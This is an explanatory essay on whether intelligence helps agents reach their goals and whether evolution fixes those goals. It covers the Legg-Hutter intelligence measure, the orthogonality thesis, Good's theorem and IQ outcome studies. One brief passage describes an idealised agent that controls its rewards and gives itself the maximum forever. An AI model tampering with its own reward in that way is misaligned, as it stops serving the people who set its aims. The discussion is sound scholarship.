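# Intelligence and goals: whether greater intelligence helps agents get what they want, and how far evolution fixes what they want

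## What intelligence, goals and success mean

Philosophers and computer scientists use "agent" to mean anything that acts in order to bring something about, such as a person, an animal, or perhaps a company or a machine. Predicting what an agent will do requires knowing what it wants and how good it is at working out what leads to what. Philosophers, psychologists and biologists have long disagreed about how the two are connected, mostly over two questions. The first is whether greater intelligence reliably makes an agent better at getting what it wants. The second is whether intelligence also shapes what the agent wants, or whether its wants come from elsewhere, as human fear of death and sexual desire come from natural selection.

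How well someone plans is a separate question from what they plan for, though the two are easily confused. A retired man, for example, might resolve to ride every bus route in his country within a year. He might build a database of timetables, work out which connections tend to fail in winter, keep a spare route ready for strike days, and finish in November with weeks to spare. His neighbours might think the whole project pointless, and they could be right, but none of them would call him stupid, and a neighbour with a complicated journey to plan would do well to ask him for help. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the same idea to its limit by imagining a machine whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

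Neither case proves that intelligence doesn't change people's goals. The man might have lost interest in buses if he had been even more intelligent, but praising his planning doesn't show that, so the claim would need a separate argument.

### Three senses of "intelligence"

Psychologists usually use "intelligence" to mean whatever intelligence tests measure. Alfred Binet devised the first modern test in France in 1905. It had thirty short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, comparing weights and remembering digits. Such tests led to the intelligence quotient, or IQ, which was at first a ratio. As the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter explain in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), testers divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Testers today fit the scores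 to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, commonly a standard deviation of 15. An IQ therefore ranks a person among other people and is not an amount of something, as a weight is.

The single number rests on Charles Spearman's 1904 discovery that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on all the others, however different the tasks look. Researchers have repeated the finding ever since. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 studies. In every study the scores correlated positively, and a single general component accounted for around 40% of the differences between people, sometimes more. Psychologists call that component the general factor, or g.

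A correlation of this kind shows that performances go together, but not why. The most common reading, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, is that g reflects a real attribute of people that causes them to do well on tests, but one can also treat g as a consequence of the scores, a summary with no single attribute behind it. In one account, set out in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, so their scores would correlate even if no general ability existed, much as sprint and long jump results correlate because both need strong legs. Deary and colleagues say the cause is still a mystery.

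A test score also measures what people can do when they try, which may be much more than they usually do. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, therefore define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" by perceptual and cognitive means. They put the correlation between overall intelligence and people's typical intellectual engagement at only about 0.45. People evidently leave much of their capacity unused, so it doesn't help them get what they want.

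Bostrom uses "intelligence" differently, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", whatever the end. By this definition, the bus traveller is highly intelligent. Bostrom distinguishes this from "rationality" because some philosophers call an agent rational only if it also has the right goals. His orthogonality thesis says that more or less any level of intelligence, in this narrow sense, could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal.

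Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would fit a fly or a computer program as well as a person. They took the common core of psychologists' definitions to be that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this idea in a mathematical model in which an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent always aims to get as much reward as possible, but what earns reward differs from one environment to the next.

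In their simplest illustration, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, since that guess is right half the time and each of the others only a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess.

An agent's score is its performance summed over every such environment:

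$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, defined mathematically as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each environment is weighted by 2 to the power of minus K, so every extra bit of complexity halves its weight. Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the resulting score.

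To see how the weights work, suppose there were only two environments, a simple one of 3 bits and a complex one of 10, with weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. A generalist that earns 0.9 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores about 0.11, while a specialist that earns nothing in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complex one scores about 0.001. This is why Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess superbly but could do nothing else. The highest score goes to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. No one can build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, because no program can compute K.

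Much depends on the weights, which critics have challenged. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that adding up performances at all assumes that success in quite different environments can be measured on a common scale. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the maxim that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification.

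The most damaging result came from Hutter himself. The length of a program depends on the computer it is written for, called the reference machine. This hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a string, because changing the machine changes the answer by at most a fixed number of bits. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the choice of machine can drastically change an agent's score. One of its constructions gives great weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some arbitrary rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. When this environment dominates the score, following the rule is an excellent strategy. With a suitable machine, any computable policy, however foolish, can score as close as one likes to the maximum, and AIXI as close as one likes to the minimum. *From AGI to ASI*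 (2026) still takes the Legg-Hutter score as its inspiration for describing superhuman machines, but only as a hypothetical continuum without exact thresholds. The result undermines this modest use less than it would a literal one.

### When the answer is true by definition

In Legg and Hutter's sense of the word, it is true but uninformative that intelligence helps agents achieve their goals, because they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. They say themselves that an agent with a very high score can operate successfully in a wide range of environments "by definition". The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, likewise considers only whether an agent can effectively achieve its goals in general situations, and treats how it does so internally as irrelevant. The psychologist Robert Sternberg goes further and defines "successful intelligence" as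 a person's skill in achieving whatever that person wants from life within his or her society, so someone who fails at this cannot be highly intelligent in his sense. This is not a fault in the definitions, which serve other purposes, but it means nobody can use them to find out whether intelligence helps agents get what they want.

Even on Legg and Hutter's definition, one may sensibly ask whether a higher score helps a given agent, in the world it lives in, to get the particular things it wants. Their score is a weighted total over all environments, so a high total does not guarantee success in any particular one. They illustrate this with a game. A stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for answering yes and loses it for answering no. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player has settled on yes, and in that round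 the stranger shoots anyone who gives that answer. An unintelligent player who never spotted the pattern might say no and live.

Whether intelligence helps agents get what they want is a fully open question only if we measure capacity and success separately. Edwin Boring's notorious 1923 remark, "Intelligence is what the tests test", is useful here because it does not mention success in life, so whether high scorers get what they want remains a matter for investigation. Deary and colleagues note that Boring offered it as a narrow starting point for discussing the tests, not as his considered opinion. The tasks on a test do have goals of a sort, but the examiner sets them, and they are rarely goals the test-takers have in their own lives. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) attempts a similar separation for machines and brains, with a measure of computational capacity that does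 not require anyone to specify goals. However, it describes that capacity as the one "that enables goal-achievement", which is a claim that would need evidence.

Bostrom's sense of "intelligence" also leaves open whether greater intelligence helps agents get what they want, though less so. We expect a skilled planner to do better than a poor one, but a good plan can fail for lack of money, health, time or luck, and planning itself takes time. From here on, "intelligence" has Bostrom's meaning, and "cognitive ability" means what the tests measure in people.

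Definitions can also prejudge the second question. _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (2025) observes that Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as separable from goals, and so assume the orthogonality thesis from the start. The paper instead holds that having a certain body already implies certain goals, and it assesses body, environment and goals as a single system. On this view, it is odd to speak of "the same intelligence with different goals". Bostrom's usage at least allows the question, since we can ask whether any skilled planner's skill has changed its goals.

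### Goals, drives and what selection favours

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Bostrom gives filing a tax return as an example of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone values filing for its own sake, but people who fail to file run into trouble that gets in the way of things they do care about. The same thing can be an instrumental goal for one person and a final goal for another, as when one wants money to buy a house and another simply likes having money.

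A drive is a built-in motive, such as hunger or fear, that makes some outcomes attractive or aversive without any reasoning. Bostrom objects to using the word for instrumental goals. People feel a drive as an urge, which willpower can sometimes resist, but they feel no such urge to pursue an instrumental goal such as paying taxes.

In biology, fitness is an organism's success in surviving and reproducing, and ultimately in passing on its genes. Natural selection favours fitness, but an animal need not want it or have any idea of it. Legg and Hutter joke that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Bacteria are extremely successful by that standard, though as far as anyone can tell they don't want anything.

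Animals very often want a proxy, which is something an agent seeks because it used to go along with fitness, or with the aim of whoever designed or trained the agent. For example, a liking for sweet things led people's ancestors to ripe fruit, which gave them energy, but a person with a diet drink now enjoys the sweetness without getting the energy. Similarly, a dog learns a trick because it wants the treat its trainer offers, and if it could get the treats by itself, it would have no further reason to do the trick. Legg and Hutter recognise that their own model has this weakness, since a perfect agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum for ever. They suggest that the human equivalent might be taking drugs.

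Wanting something is different from having a desire that selection favoured because of its effects, though people often confuse the two. Parental love may exist because parents who loved their children left more descendants, but what a loving mother wants is for her child to be well. The evolutionary explanation, which she may never have heard of, concerns where her desire came from. It does not imply that she secretly wants copies of her genes and values the child as a means to them.

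### Whose goals, and how anyone can tell

Goal achievement is the extent to which an agent gets what it wants, judged by its own final goals. The bus traveller wasted a year by his neighbours' standards, but those don't count here. An agent's own goals can be hard to establish, even for the agent. Armstrong calls the problem very tricky and settles for an informal test, in which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if an agent ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

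Suppose a woman smokes a packet a day and tells her friends that she wants to stop. Whether she starts the evening at home, at a party or in a strange town where the shops have shut, she ends it with a cigarette. By Armstrong's test, smoking is one of her goals, although her stated aim is to quit. If she thought it over calmly, knowing all the facts about her health, she might prefer something that matches neither her words nor her conduct, such as keeping the one cigarette after dinner and giving up the rest.

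None of these is obviously her real goal. People sometimes state an aim because it pleases others or lets them think well of themselves, and she may be saying what her daughter hopes to hear. Choices reflect beliefs and cravings as well as wants. If she wrongly thinks her brand is harmless, her buying it shows little about how much she values her lungs. Considered preferences sound the most authoritative, but nobody can observe them. And if her true goals are the ones she would have after reasoning better, then her goals are defined partly by intelligence, and that definition already answers part of the second question.

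The choice between these standards also affects whether we conclude that greater intelligence helps agents get what they want. Suppose the smoker is very clever, and uses her intelligence to remember where she can buy cigarettes late at night and to find persuasive reasons to put off quitting. Her intelligence has served her well if we judge by her choices, but has helped her fail if we judge by what she tells her friends. Bostrom remarks that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. If he is right, the smoker herself may be unable to say which judgement is correct.

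Researchers who follow thousands of people for decades cannot judge each person's success by that person's own goals. They instead record schooling, occupation, health and length of life, which most people want, though often as means to other things. A long life may be a fair measure of success for the smoker, but for the man on the buses the researchers would have had to count the routes he rode.

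## When more cognitive capacity must help, and when it cannot

In one idealised case, learning more before acting never leaves an agent worse off on average, whatever it wants. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, in answer to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse might estimate its chances knowing only that the champion jockey will ride it, or knowing that and much more. The puzzle is why they should bet on the second estimate when each may be correct given the facts behind it. Good answered that people who use the extra facts can expect to do at least as well, and often better. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had left a similar proof among his unpublished notes (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

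### Free information and the ideal agent

The theorem concerns an act's expected utility, which is the average value to the agent of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Good imagined an agent who must choose between several acts and can first make an observation without giving anything up. He proved that observing and then choosing has at least as much expected utility as choosing straight away. It has more if there is any chance that the agent will learn from the observation that another act is better than its original choice.

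Suppose a woman is about to walk to the shops and thinks the probability of rain is 0.3. An umbrella is a nuisance to carry but keeps her dry, so taking it has a utility of 0.6 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a utility of 1 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Without a forecast, leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7, so she leaves it.

Suppose she can check a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. The probability that it predicts rain and the day is wet is 0.24 (0.3 × 0.8), and the probability that it predicts rain and the day stays dry is 0.14 (0.7 × 0.2). After a forecast of rain, the probability of rain is therefore 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, and she should take the umbrella. After a dry forecast, it falls to about 0.1, and she should leave the umbrella at home. The table divides each act's expected utility between the two forecasts.

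| | Rain forecast | Dry forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 0.140 | 0.560 | 0.700 |
| Take the umbrella | 0.228 | 0.372 | 0.600 |
| Better act in each column | 0.228 | 0.560 | 0.788 |

If she ignores the forecast, she gets the total of a single row, which is at most 0.7. If she uses it, she can pick the larger number in each column, for a total of 0.788. The forecast is therefore worth 0.088 to her, and she should go without it if the money or trouble it takes outweighs that gain.

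Good's proof makes the same comparison for any number of acts and any number of possible observations:

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

Here j is an act, k is something the agent might observe, and f(j,k) is the entry in row j and column k. The left side is the sum of the largest entries in each column, and the right side is the largest row total. The left side can't be smaller, because each entry in the row with the largest total is at most the largest entry in its column. In other words, the agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. If the woman's forecast were right only 60% of the time, she would leave the umbrella at home whatever it predicted, so checking it would neither help nor hurt her.

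The guarantee holds on average, not every day. The forecast has a 14% chance of making the agent carry an umbrella on a dry day, which loses her 0.4, and a 24% chance of saving her from a soaking, which gains her 0.6. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, warns against thinking the theorem obvious, because true evidence can still mislead. The averages also depend on the agent's own probabilities, so she may do worse by following the forecast if she is badly wrong about the climate or the forecaster.

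The other assumptions are demanding too. The agent must always choose the act with the highest expected utility, and must revise its probabilities by the standard rule, which Good's proof takes for granted. What it learns must be true, and exactly one of the possible observations must occur. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that the agent's acts must also not affect which state the world is in. Carrying an umbrella meets this condition because it doesn't change the weather, but many choices affect what the agent is uncertain about, especially choices that involve other people.

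### From information to thinking

A forecast gives an agent new information from outside, whereas intelligence is largely the ability to work things out from what one already knows. The theorem's ideal agent has nothing to work out, because standard probability theory requires it to be certain of every logical truth from the start. To learn anything about intelligence from the theorem, we have to extend it to agents who don't yet know what follows from their own information.

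Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, show why the usual calculation of what information is worth needs changing. In their example, a secret number worth $1,000,000 to you is locked in a safe whose combination is 40 binary digits long. The usual calculation values learning the first 20 digits at zero, because they give you no information about the secret. But knowing them reduces the search from about a trillion combinations to about a million, and people would plainly pay for that. Halpern and Pass therefore treat the agent as choosing between methods of calculation, and the agent may be unsure what answer each method will give and how long it will take. This gives a value to a tip that speeds up the search and to a faster computer.

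Pettigrew instead follows the philosopher Ian Hacking and treats reasoning as another way of ruling out possibilities. In his example, a student who is new to logic wonders whether a certain formula is true in every case. There are four cases to check, so there are sixteen possible patterns of answers, only one of which makes the formula always true. The student starts by giving that pattern a probability of 1/16. Each case he works through rules out half of the remaining patterns, and the probability rises to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and then 1. The other fifteen patterns were logically impossible all along, but he couldn't have known that until he did the work. On this view, a step of reasoning is like a look at the forecast, and free reasoning cannot lower expected utility.

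This extension also assumes that the student fills in the table without mistakes, that he has sensible probabilities for conclusions he hasn't reached, and that his thinking doesn't change his goals. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) connects Good's result with the hope that an agent could trust a smarter version of itself, but the agent would have little reason to trust it if the smarter version wanted something else.

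Extra cognitive capacity should help an agent because a stronger reasoner can do whatever a weaker one would, and may notice something better. For example, an agent that can think ten steps ahead can also stop after two. This argument holds only if the extra capacity uses no additional resources and nobody else responds to it. It also doesn't imply that brighter people earn more, which depends on how their lives actually go.

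### The cost of thinking

Thinking takes time and effort. A pedestrian who stops in the road to work out the speed of an oncoming lorry would do better to jump out of the way. Halpern and Pass give an example in which you win $1,000 for correctly saying whether a certain number is prime, lose $1,000 if you are wrong, and get $1 if you pass. Without a computer, many people would be wise to pass on all but the easiest numbers. The answer follows from arithmetic they already know, but trying to work it out would take more effort than it is worth, or leave them too unsure to bet.

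When each extra bit of thought lowers an agent's score, the agent should stop at some point. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, an agent guesses whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1, using signals that are each somewhat more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose that each signal is right 70% of the time, a correct guess earns 1 point, and each signal read subtracts 0.03. An agent that reads one signal and follows it is right 70% of the time and nets 0.67 points on average. Reading three and going with the majority raises its accuracy to about 78% and its average net score to 0.694. Reading five raises its accuracy to about 84%, but the extra deductions bring the net score down to 0.687.

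Someone who behaved like this would look stubborn, because no evidence after the first few signals would affect them. Halpern and Pass suggest that people may give too much weight to first impressions because taking in information requires effort. They offer a similar explanation for why older Harvard professors, already enrolled in a health plan, chose new options much less often than new colleagues did. In their model, people trying to save mental effort would behave this way, but that doesn't show that this was the professors' reason.

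None of this makes thinking well a disadvantage. *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement* (2013) distinguishes a plan's "object value", which is what it would be worth if working it out took no time or other resources, from its "comprehensive value", which is what remains after subtracting the value of the resources used. A quicker thinker loses less value working out the same plan, and can keep going for longer before it has to stop. For example, someone with a good computer can easily make money from the bet on prime numbers.

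However, cognitive capacity can take a lot of energy to maintain, even when an agent isn't using it. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses roughly a fifth of the energy the body consumes at rest. Biologists who have bred animals to learn better have also found that the improvement can come with drawbacks. An agent that lives where there is little to learn may therefore be better off with a smaller brain and more fat.

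### When others know how well you reason

Good's agent decides alone, but when other people base their choices on what they expect an agent to do, its reputation for clear thinking can be a handicap. The economist Kaushik Basu devised a game in 1994 to show how large this handicap can be, and describes it in his Scientific American article *The Traveler's Dilemma*.

An airline has lost two suitcases that contained identical antiques. The manager, who doesn't know what the antiques were worth, asks the owners, Lucy and Pete, to each write down a value in whole dollars from 2 to 100 without consulting each other. If they write the same number, each receives that amount. If the numbers differ, he treats the lower one as the true value. He pays $2 more than that value to the person who wrote it and $2 less than that value to the other.

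Suppose Lucy and Pete both intend to write 100. Lucy notices that she will get $101 if she writes 99. But Pete can work this out too, so she should expect him to write 99. She would then get $100 by writing 98, but only $99 by writing 99. The same reasoning leads them down to 2, the lowest number allowed. *On Rationality in the Traveler's Dilemma* (2018) presents this reasoning as a series of eliminations. A claim of 99 never does worse than 100 and sometimes does better, so a rational player rules out 100. With 100 gone, 98 has the same advantage over 99, and so on down to 2. The pair (2, 2) is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own number.

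Two perfect reasoners who know this about each other therefore leave with $2 each, while two people who asked for the maximum would leave with $100 each. Yet Lucy's intelligence alone does not hurt her. If she knows that Pete will naively write 100, she can write 99 and take $101, the most anyone can win. Her reasoning leads her to write 2 only if she believes that Pete is perfectly rational, that he believes the same of her, and so on without end.

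Real players rarely believe this. Basu reports that most people choose 100 or close to it, including some who fully understand the logic. David Wolpert, who has modelled the game, told Science News that people expect others to be imperfectly rational and so lower their number by only a couple of steps. A clever player who predicts this will also write a high number and do well. The game is therefore better evidence against a certain theory of rational play than against intelligence, although it does show that two agents can be worse off because each is certain of the other's abilities.

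The economist Thomas Schelling argued more broadly in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that someone who is plainly able to understand a threat and respond sensibly to it is a good person to threaten. A bank clerk who knows the combination to the safe would be sensible to open it at gunpoint, so robbers who know she is sensible have a reason to bring a gun. If she didn't know the combination, and the robbers knew that, they might not come at all. Knowing the combination therefore puts her in danger, whereas in Halpern and Pass's example it would have been worth a fortune.

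Schelling's remedy was commitment, which means visibly giving up options. The bank can fit a time lock and put a notice in the window. Thinking of this takes some intelligence, so intelligent agents can often escape the trouble their intelligence causes. They can't escape it only when they can't bind themselves or can't convince others that they have. Commitment might be especially hard for an agent that could always think of a way around its own promises.

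### Aims that calculation spoils

Even an agent on its own can want things that it is less likely to get by trying for them. An insomniac who keeps checking whether he is asleep yet is using his intelligence to pursue his goal, but he would be more likely to fall asleep if he stopped. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick noticed the same difficulty with pleasure in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), and called it the fundamental paradox of hedonism. People who think constantly about their own enjoyment tend to enjoy themselves less. One of his examples was study, which people enjoy most when they are so curious about the subject that they forget about themselves.

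He didn't conclude that the pursuit of pleasure was hopeless. Someone who understands the problem can choose absorbing work and good company, then stop checking whether they bring pleasure. Intelligence still helps, because that choice takes judgement, but the person has to apply it beforehand and not during the activity itself. This isn't easy for everyone, and it may be especially hard for reflective people.

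Defenders of Good's theorem can reply that it still holds in these cases. According to the philosopher Gregory Wheeler, the traditional view is that learning has a hidden drawback in every apparent exception, so the information isn't free, as the theorem requires. If someone tells you on page one of a detective story who the murderer is, for instance, you pay no money but lose the suspense. We can likewise say that the insomniac's calculations deprive him of the rest he wants. This reply saves the theorem but makes it much less useful in practice, because we have to know whether thinking does any harm before we can tell whether the theorem applies.

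### Ceilings

In some tasks, performance cannot improve beyond a certain point. Two competent players of noughts and crosses will always draw, and extra intelligence would not let either of them force a win. Draughts is far more complicated, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved by computer that it too ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A stronger player can still beat a weaker one by setting traps, so how much extra intelligence helps also depends on the opponent.

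Chance sets another kind of limit. Nobody can expect to guess more than half the tosses of a fair coin correctly. The woman with the umbrella would get 0.88 on average from a perfect forecast (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1), and understanding the weather better could not raise that average, because it would still rain on three days in ten. To do better she would need a new option, such as a lift in a neighbour's car.

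Prediction also becomes difficult in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the starting conditions twice as accurately then extends the useful forecast by two days. Measuring them a thousand times as accurately extends it by about twenty days, and a million times as accurately by about forty. Each equal extension requires multiplying the precision again, so even an enormous advantage in intelligence or equipment lets an agent predict only modestly further ahead.

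In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes that we think about the limits on what intelligence can achieve as economists think about production. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, more intelligence may add little when something else is in short supply. Amodei calls the benefit of a further increase the "marginal returns to intelligence" and lists five things that can hold it down: the slowness of the outside world, a lack of data, unpredictability, constraints from other people such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have too little data to choose between their many ingenious theories.

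Time spent waiting can greatly limit the gains from faster thinking. If developing a drug takes one year of thinking and four years of waiting for patients' results, a team that thinks ten times as fast will finish in 4.1 years instead of five, and even a team that thinks infinitely fast will need four years.

Amodei regards many of these limits as temporary. Over time, an intelligent agent could design a laboratory test that avoids some of the waiting, or help to build the bigger particle accelerator. He thinks that more talented researchers could make the most important biological discoveries at least ten times as often. His evidence is that a small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. He also notes that CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, had been known since the 1980s, but it took 25 years for anyone to see that it could be used to edit genes. The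 delay suggests that a good idea was missing. The repeated successes are weaker evidence for his view, because scientists who have made one discovery also tend to get more money, better equipment and better students.

### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating intelligence as a form of control. They distinguish a system's capabilities from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. A brilliant prisoner may know how to run the country but be unable to leave his cell. Similarly, knowing that it will rain doesn't give the woman with the umbrella a car.

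*AI as Normal Technology* attributes human power to the use of tools rather than to raw intelligence. This is partly right, because people today can do far more than people of ten thousand years ago, whose brains were much like ours. But inventing those tools took intelligence, and an animal with our hands and a chimpanzee's brain would be unlikely to invent a steam engine. The argument shows that an intelligent agent may be unable to get what it wants now, but that could change if it can turn its intelligence into tools, money or allies, and if others let it.

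The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in the newsletter Noahpinion, makes the related claim that intelligence has a maximum and that people are already fairly near it. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly the efficiency with which a mind turns experience into skill. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since at some point the ball is so round that any improvement is marginal. Chollet accepts that clever individuals haven't quite reached the limit. His claim is also only about efficiency, and two equally efficient minds could differ greatly in speed and memory, and therefore in how well they plan.

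The best human performance so far is a poor guide to where such limits lie. For centuries human masters played the strongest chess anyone had seen, but computer programs now easily beat the world champion, so the masters cannot have been close to the ceiling. In noughts and crosses, we know that the limit applies to every possible player because we can check all the games. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that progress will stop at the level they describe, and they say they don't know what would come after it.

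## What test scores predict about human lives

Researchers have studied how much cognitive ability helps real people by testing large numbers of children and young adults and checking on them years later. Theory can't settle the question, because real people have limited time to think, compete with one another and sometimes have bad luck. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2015), by the sociologist Tarmo Strenze, presents his meta-analysis of dozens of such studies, first published in 2007. He used only studies that measured ability before success, because otherwise a good job might have improved the score.

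After correcting for measurement error, Strenze found that ability correlated at 0.56 with people's level of education, 0.43 with the status of their occupation and 0.20 with their income. Most of the data came from the United States. Some samples were too young to have settled into careers. When he kept only samples with an average age below 19 at the test and above 29 at the follow-up, the correlations were 0.56, 0.45 and 0.23.

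Suppose Anna has an IQ of 115 and Beth has an IQ of 100, a difference of one standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.20 between IQ and income, our best guess is that Anna's income will be a fifth of a standard deviation higher than Beth's. A typical person with Anna's score would earn more than about 58% of people, and a typical person with Beth's would earn more than 50%. But incomes vary a great deal among people with the same score, so the person with Beth's score would earn more in about 44 out of 100 such pairs. The table repeats the calculation for four of the outcomes in Strenze's thesis. The calculation assumes each outcome follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true of income.

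| Outcome | People studied | Correlation with ability | Typical percentile at IQ 115 | Chance that Anna does better than Beth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 84,828 | 0.56 | 71st | 68% |
| Occupation | 72,290 | 0.43 | 67th | 63% |
| Income | 58,758 | 0.20 | 58th | 56% |
| Happiness | 2,546 | 0.05 | 52nd | 51% |

A person with an IQ of 130 would earn more than a person with an IQ of 85 only about two times in three. Cognitive ability is therefore a poor predictor of one person's income, although it is one of the better predictors available. Strenze found that personality traits such as conscientiousness predict income less well.

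He also collected other researchers' meta-analyses, covering 35 outcomes. Ability had a correlation of 0.53 with supervisors' ratings of how well people did their jobs, but only 0.25 with becoming the leader of a group, 0.17 with creativity, 0.10 with popularity and 0.07 with success in negotiation. The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa has an evolutionary explanation for this kind of pattern. He thinks that people have inherited special mechanisms for tasks their ancestors faced, such as finding food and cooperating, and that they use general intelligence for new ones, such as passing exams. A simpler explanation is that schoolwork and office work resemble the tests more than becoming popular does. Binet, after all, designed his test to pick out schoolchildren who needed extra help.

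### Family and schooling

Parents' status predicts success nearly as well as a child's own ability. In Strenze's meta-analysis, an index of the parents' social and economic position correlated at 0.55 with the child's eventual education, 0.38 with occupation and 0.18 with income. Well-off parents might therefore be the real cause of both the high score and the good job, if they pay for tutoring and know the right employers.

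Many researchers have tried to separate the effects of ability and family background by statistical adjustment, which in effect compares people whose parents had similar schooling, jobs and incomes. Strenze concludes from their work that ability still predicts success among people of similar background, and that background still predicts it among people of similar ability. But surveys rarely record everything that matters about a home, such as how often the parents read to their children.

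Comparing siblings gets around part of this problem. Two sisters usually grow up in the same house on the same income, so if the brighter one tends to earn more, their parents' wealth is unlikely to be the reason. Sanders Korenman and Christopher Winship in 1995, and Charles Murray in 2002, compared American siblings and found that the one with the higher score tended to do better. This is some of the best evidence that ability itself makes a difference. It isn't conclusive, because siblings also differ in personality, health and many of their genes, and parents may spend more on the child who does well at school.

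*Occupational Success Across the Lifespan* (2025) used data on 4,387 people in Germany who had taken intelligence tests in late childhood. Their scores predicted their later income and occupational status better than their family background did. But both effects almost disappeared when the analysis controlled for education.

Intelligence may have helped even people who earn no more than others in their occupation. A bright girl whose marks get her into medical school may go on to earn no more than the average doctor, but without her ability she might not have become a doctor at all. It is unclear why her education paid off. She may have learned useful skills, or employers may simply have wanted the certificate. Strenze describes a "credentialist" explanation, in which high scorers succeed partly because colleges and employers use tests to choose people, so the tests help to create the success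 they predict. He found only one published study that had examined this idea directly.

Education can't always be the whole explanation. Ganzach (2011) studied people who each had 12 years of education. Family background affected their pay only through their starting wage, whereas intelligence mainly affected how quickly their pay rose afterwards. One likely reason is that employers know little about new recruits but can see after a few years who does the job well. Consistent with this, Strenze found that the correlation between ability and income was about zero for people in their early twenties, many of whom were presumably still studying, and about 0.3 for those in their late thirties.

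A single score also leaves out some of what people are good at. In *Why Two People with the Same IQ Can End Up Living Very Different Lives*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams describes research on specific abilities, such as being better with numbers than with words. In that research, IQ predicted income and occupation more strongly as people got older, while the specific abilities had a fairly steady effect throughout adulthood. Two people with the same IQ may therefore suit quite different jobs. One might make a good engineer and the other a good lawyer, and each might struggle in the other's job.

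Success can also affect intelligence. Kulikowski and Ganzach (2024) point out in *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* that poverty may lower test scores and that demanding work may improve people's thinking. Testing people before they start work rules out the effect of their jobs, but not the effect of a poor childhood.

### Whether someone can be too clever

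In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested the common belief that intelligence stops helping, or even starts to do harm, beyond an IQ of about 120. They used four studies that had followed a total of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, the earliest from 1957, to see how ability in youth related to later work, education, health and social life. For each outcome, they checked whether a curve fitted the data better than a straight line. The line should flatten where ability stops helping and turn down where it does harm.

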